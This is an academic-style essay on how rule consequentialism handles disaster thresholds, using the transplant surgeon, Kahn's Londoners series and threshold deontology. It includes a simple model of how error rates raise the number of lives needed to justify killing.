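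Woollard shows that a single standard of disaster would not work for all rules. If one death never counted as a disaster, the rules would forbid breaking a promise to save a life, but if it always did, they would permit cutting off one person's legs to save another's life. Woollard therefore defines a disaster relative to a prohibition and a context. An outcome is a disaster if and only if the ideal code would permit people to break that prohibition in that context to avoid it.

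By this definition, three deaths are probably a disaster relative to the promise about the jockey club, since the best rule about promises presumably lets the friend give the money to a hospital that will use it to save three patients. If the code permits people to redirect threats, three deaths are also a disaster relative to the ban on killing when someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley.

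We can't use the definition to decide whether three deaths are a disaster in the surgeon's case, because it defines a disaster as whatever the code counts as one. So the surgeon can't judge her three patients' deaths disastrous and conclude that she may kill. A rule consequentialist first has to compare codes that set the threshold for disaster at three, ten, a hundred or a million deaths. A code that sets it at three is the permissive code for surgeons, which is worse than the strict one if fear, abuse and mistakes do more harm than the killings do good. In that case, three deaths are not a disaster when the rule forbids a surgeon to kill her patient. Otherwise they are, and Hooker's distinction between larger and smaller disasters gives the young man no further protection.

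### How mistakes raise the number

Surgeons can be wrong about whether a killing will save anyone. Let *q* be the probability that it saves nobody, so that it saves *n* people with probability 1 − *q*. The victim dies in either case. Killing therefore saves lives on average only if

*n*(1 − *q*) > 1.

If *q* is 0.9, *n* must be more than 10, and if *q* is 0.99, *n* must be more than 100. With three patients, the killing passes this test as long as *q* is below two-thirds, and a competent transplant surgeon presumably fails much less often than that. The risk that an operation will fail is therefore not enough to rule out killing the young man.

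But *q* has to cover every killing that people would commit because they accepted the rule, including killings by people who wrongly thought it applied. The ignorance, haste and bias that Hooker finds in everyday calculation would produce such mistakes. If the rule rarely applies, even careful people will kill by mistake more often than they kill rightly. In the earlier example of secret killings, surgeons killed ten people rightly and about a hundred by mistake, which makes *q* about 0.91 and the threshold about 11.

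An act consequentialist can use the same formula, but with the chance that this particular surgeon is wrong on this occasion, which in the story is zero. A rule consequentialist uses the error rate among all the people who accept the rule. Only rule consequentialism makes the unreliability of other surgeons a reason to protect the young man from a surgeon who is certain to be right.

The number of lives at stake, even if very large, does not automatically outweigh the risk of error. Suppose chances to save a thousand people by killing one are a hundred times rarer than chances to save ten, but people wrongly believe they have each kind of chance equally often. If most of these beliefs are false, someone who thinks she can save a thousand is about a hundred times less likely to be right, so killing one to save a thousand is no better on average than killing one to save ten. A code could require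 better evidence for more extraordinary claims. Several laboratories can confirm an epidemic, but a man who hears that he must kill his neighbour to save the world usually has no one to confirm it.

The formula leaves out fear and abuse. If each killing under the rule also did as much harm as the loss of *c* further lives, *n*(1 − *q*) would have to be more than 1 + *c*. The last column of the table uses an invented figure of 5 for *c*.

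| Chance that the killing saves nobody | *n* must exceed, counting only mistakes | *n* must exceed, with fear and abuse costing five more lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 600 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

In practice, *c* would depend on the threshold. Patients would have much less to fear from a rule that applied only when a thousand lives were at stake, because it would hardly ever apply and no transplant could save that many people. The rule would also be harder to abuse, since a murderer would find it harder to fake an epidemic than a tissue match. A code with a high threshold gives up the lives that transplants would have saved but avoids most of the fear. A rule consequentialist can therefore reasonably expect the threshold for killing to be far above three, though nobody knows *q* or *c* well enough to say how far.

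### Eight million Londoners

Somewhere between three lives and a million, then, refusing to kill changes from right to wrong. Arneson challenged rule consequentialists to explain why they should make exceptions only for disasters. In a passage that Woollard quotes, he asks why it is not irrational and wrong to follow an improved code into a *near* disaster if it is irrational and wrong to follow the code into a disaster.

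Kahn (2013) developed the challenge in *Rule consequentialism and disasters* with a series of cases. A demon is about to torture 8,000,000 people in London for a year, and only a lie from John to Harriet will stop it. Clearly John should lie. He should also lie if the demon threatens only 7,999,999. Kahn thought that if we keep removing one Londoner at a time, we must eventually reach a number too small to be a disaster. On this view, John must then tell the truth and let the demon torture everyone who is left, even though one more victim would have made it right to lie.

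Kahn answers that the boundary is exact and that rule consequentialists can explain where it comes from. A situation is a disaster if and only if allowing everyone to break the rule when that is the only way to prevent it would have better consequences on the whole than not allowing them to. The boundary is exact because the consequences of allowing this are either better or not. For a rule consequentialist, the line is not arbitrary, because she thinks only the code with the best consequences could make such a line matter.

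Woollard thinks the example is badly chosen, since sparing even one Londoner a year's torture would surely justify a lie. The series works better if John has to cut off Harriet's finger, and better still, for our purposes, if he has to kill her. Woollard then denies that the boundary is exact. Kahn's version of the theory ranks codes by what would happen if everyone accepted them, and ignores how hard it would be to get people to internalise them. Hardly anybody could learn a separate threshold for every combination of rule, sacrifice and context. People would also have to see an enormous moral difference between, say, 412 victims and 411, but none between 411 and 410.

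We do accept some sharp lines. On the M3, an English motorway, the speed limit is 70 miles an hour, and a driver doing 71 breaks the law. Woollard replies that this line is useful because it helps people avoid driving dangerously and makes penalties fairer, whereas few people ever have to decide how many Londoners must be at stake to justify the loss of a finger.

This reply seems right about demons, but weaker for a rule that permits killing. If the rule is vague, a surgeon who wants to believe that she has enough patients to justify a killing could stretch the word "disaster". An exact threshold would help only a little, because she could exaggerate the number of patients just as easily. A court that had to approve the killing in advance would protect patients better.

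Kahn and Woollard may also be talking about different things. There may be an exact fact about which of two codes would do more good, even if the better code permits killing to save "a great many" people without giving a number. Hooker welcomes this imprecision in the rules, and thinks we would distrust a theory that specified exactly how bad things must get before we may do something abhorrent.

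Woollard says that some cases in between are hard, because killing is neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong. The ideal code includes dispositions to feel guilt and to blame, so it can treat these cases differently from clear ones. Perhaps nobody should blame a surgeon who kills one person to save several hundred, though she ought to feel a kind of regret. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which concerns a similar puzzle about which beings count morally, rejects the reply that the threshold is merely vague. It proposes that crossing the threshold makes a moderate difference, not a radical one. A rule consequentialist could borrow this idea and say that a surgeon who kills to save slightly too few people does something only a little worse than one who kills to save just enough.

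None of this fully answers Arneson, who can set aside borderline cases and ask about ten patients, if ten is clearly too few to count as a disaster. The surgeon still lets ten people die to spare one. Whether that is irrational depends on why the code contains a disaster rule. If a rule consequentialist adopted it because she thought nobody could reasonably let a disaster happen for the sake of a rule, she has admitted that consequences can overrule the code, and she has no good reason to limit this to disasters. But if she adopted it because a code that includes it does more good, she has not admitted this. Acceptance of a rule that let surgeons kill one person to save ten might do more harm than good, even if acceptance of a rule that let them kill one to save a million would not. She can then give the same answer for ten patients as for three, though it won't satisfy critics who found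 it unsatisfying for three.

### When two rules conflict

Woodard thinks the disaster rule misdescribes these cases by making it look as if a new reason to kill appears when enough people are in danger. The surgeon already has a reason to save her patients when there are three of them, and it would be strange if a different kind of reason replaced it at some larger number. We would then have to explain both why the new reason appears and why killing changes from wrong to right at the same number.

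On Woodard's reading, the code contains an ordinary rule about preventing harm, which gives the surgeon a reason to save her patients however few they are. The disaster rule only ranks the reasons she already has, by specifying when preventing harm matters more than not killing. Her reason not to kill the young man remains even when a million lives outweigh it, so killing him would still call for regret and perhaps for compensation to his family.

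Rule consequentialism can admit a general reason to prevent harm, or even to promote the good, without becoming act consequentialism. Woodard compares it with the view of W. D. Ross, whom nobody considers an act consequentialist, though he recognised a duty to do good alongside several other duties that often outweigh it.

Eggleston (2007), in *Conflicts of Rules in Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that Hooker has no satisfactory account of how someone like the surgeon should tell which reason is weightier. A theory might rank its rules in a fixed order, as Rawls puts his first principle of justice before his second, or it might require people to weigh the rules intuitively. Hooker writes that people "will have to rely on judgement" when general duties conflict, and that his theory sometimes shares the indeterminacy of conventional morality.

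Relying on judgement is risky for a rule consequentialist. If the surgeon judges by asking which act would do the most good, she is an act consequentialist whenever two rules conflict, as Smart said of Toulmin. Two rules conflict whenever she could save people by killing someone. If she instead consults her moral intuitions, those intuitions, rather than the code, seem to determine what is wrong.

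A rule consequentialist can reply that the code also determines how strong people's motives should be. Hooker says that people who have internalised the code would break a small promise to prevent a huge loss, but would not break a solemn one to prevent a small loss. Similarly, the best code would teach surgeons an aversion to killing strong enough to stop them from killing one person to save three, but not to save a million. A surgeon who uses her judgement would then be acting on dispositions that the code gave her, without calculating the consequences afresh.

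This works well enough at the extremes. Near the threshold, an agent's opposing dispositions may be about equally strong, and someone else brought up on the same code may decide differently. If neither of them is mistaken, the code leaves the matter open. That is a limitation in a theory meant to say which acts are wrong, but it is tolerable if such cases are rare and moral reality is as untidy as Woollard thinks. It would be much more serious if sacrificing one person to save three were such a case.

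### Deontologists with a threshold

Many philosophers who reject consequentialism also think that the ban on killing gives way when enough lives are at stake. These deontologists hold that some kinds of act can be wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of act that holds only up to a point.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates the appeal of letting prohibitions give way when enough is at stake. In its example, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying that one should do justice even if the world perishes, and an absolutist will refuse to torture however many people would die. Threshold deontologists refuse only until the consequences become dire enough. Some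 set the same threshold for every prohibition. Others use a sliding scale, on which it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. What counts as a disaster also varies in Hooker's view, much as the threshold does on the sliding scale.

Deontologists therefore have the Londoners problem too, since they must explain why the threshold is a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. Kahn argues that every plausible theory needs something like a disaster rule, so any vagueness in such a rule is no reason to prefer a rival to rule consequentialism.

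The philosopher Larry Alexander raised a stranger problem. Suppose the surgeon may kill the young man only if this saves at least a thousand people, and 999 are dying. If she infects one more person, she may kill him and save all thousand. It is absurd that she could make the killing permissible by putting somebody else in danger. A rule consequentialist can reply that the best code would forbid people to create emergencies in order to make killing permissible, because allowing this would invite abuse. A second reply is that if the threshold is vague, the surgeon could not know that one more victim would make the difference. Deontologists can use the second reply too, and can easily supply their own reason why she may not infect anyone.

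It is also unclear how to reason above the threshold. Suppose killing the young man will save a million people, and killing a second man will save three more. If only consequences count above the threshold, the surgeon must kill both. A rule consequentialist can say that the disaster rule covers only what is needed to prevent the disaster. The second killing would save only three people, so it is forbidden, as in the original case.

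Woodard claims that rule consequentialism explains why preventing harm sometimes takes precedence over a constraint, and that other theories that reject absolute bans offer no similar explanation. He has a point, because rule consequentialism uses the effects of accepting a rule to explain both why surgeons may not kill for three patients and why they may kill for a million. A threshold deontologist usually explains the ban by what the surgeon owes the young man. She can add that the dying have claims too, which eventually outweigh his, but then she must say why three claims do not outweigh one. She could give extra weight to what the surgeon does herself. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sliding threshold may then yield the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives more weight to agents' own acts, like the one on which a killing by Jim counted as much as *w*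 killings by others.

So the rule consequentialist explains the threshold better, though it is less clear that this is true of the ban. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem*, discusses a lottery, invented by G. A. Cohen, that takes one eye from people who have two and gives it to the blind. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours this lottery, since the blind are worse off than people with one eye, but the unease of everyone who might be drawn counts against it. Everyone else would feel safer, however, if a society bred a small group of people as donors, for vital organs as well as eyes. If doctors let the donors live to a certain age first, the donors might still be better off than the terminally ill, and in that case giving priority to the worst off would not protect them.

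Lawlor claims only that it is unclear whether the benefits of breeding donors would outweigh the costs, not that the best code would permit it. If they did, three deaths would count as a disaster relative to the rule against killing the donors. Hooker conceded to Lawlor that many people will find the very idea of comparing these costs and benefits counterintuitive, whatever the result. A deontologist can condemn the breeding of donors without making the comparison.
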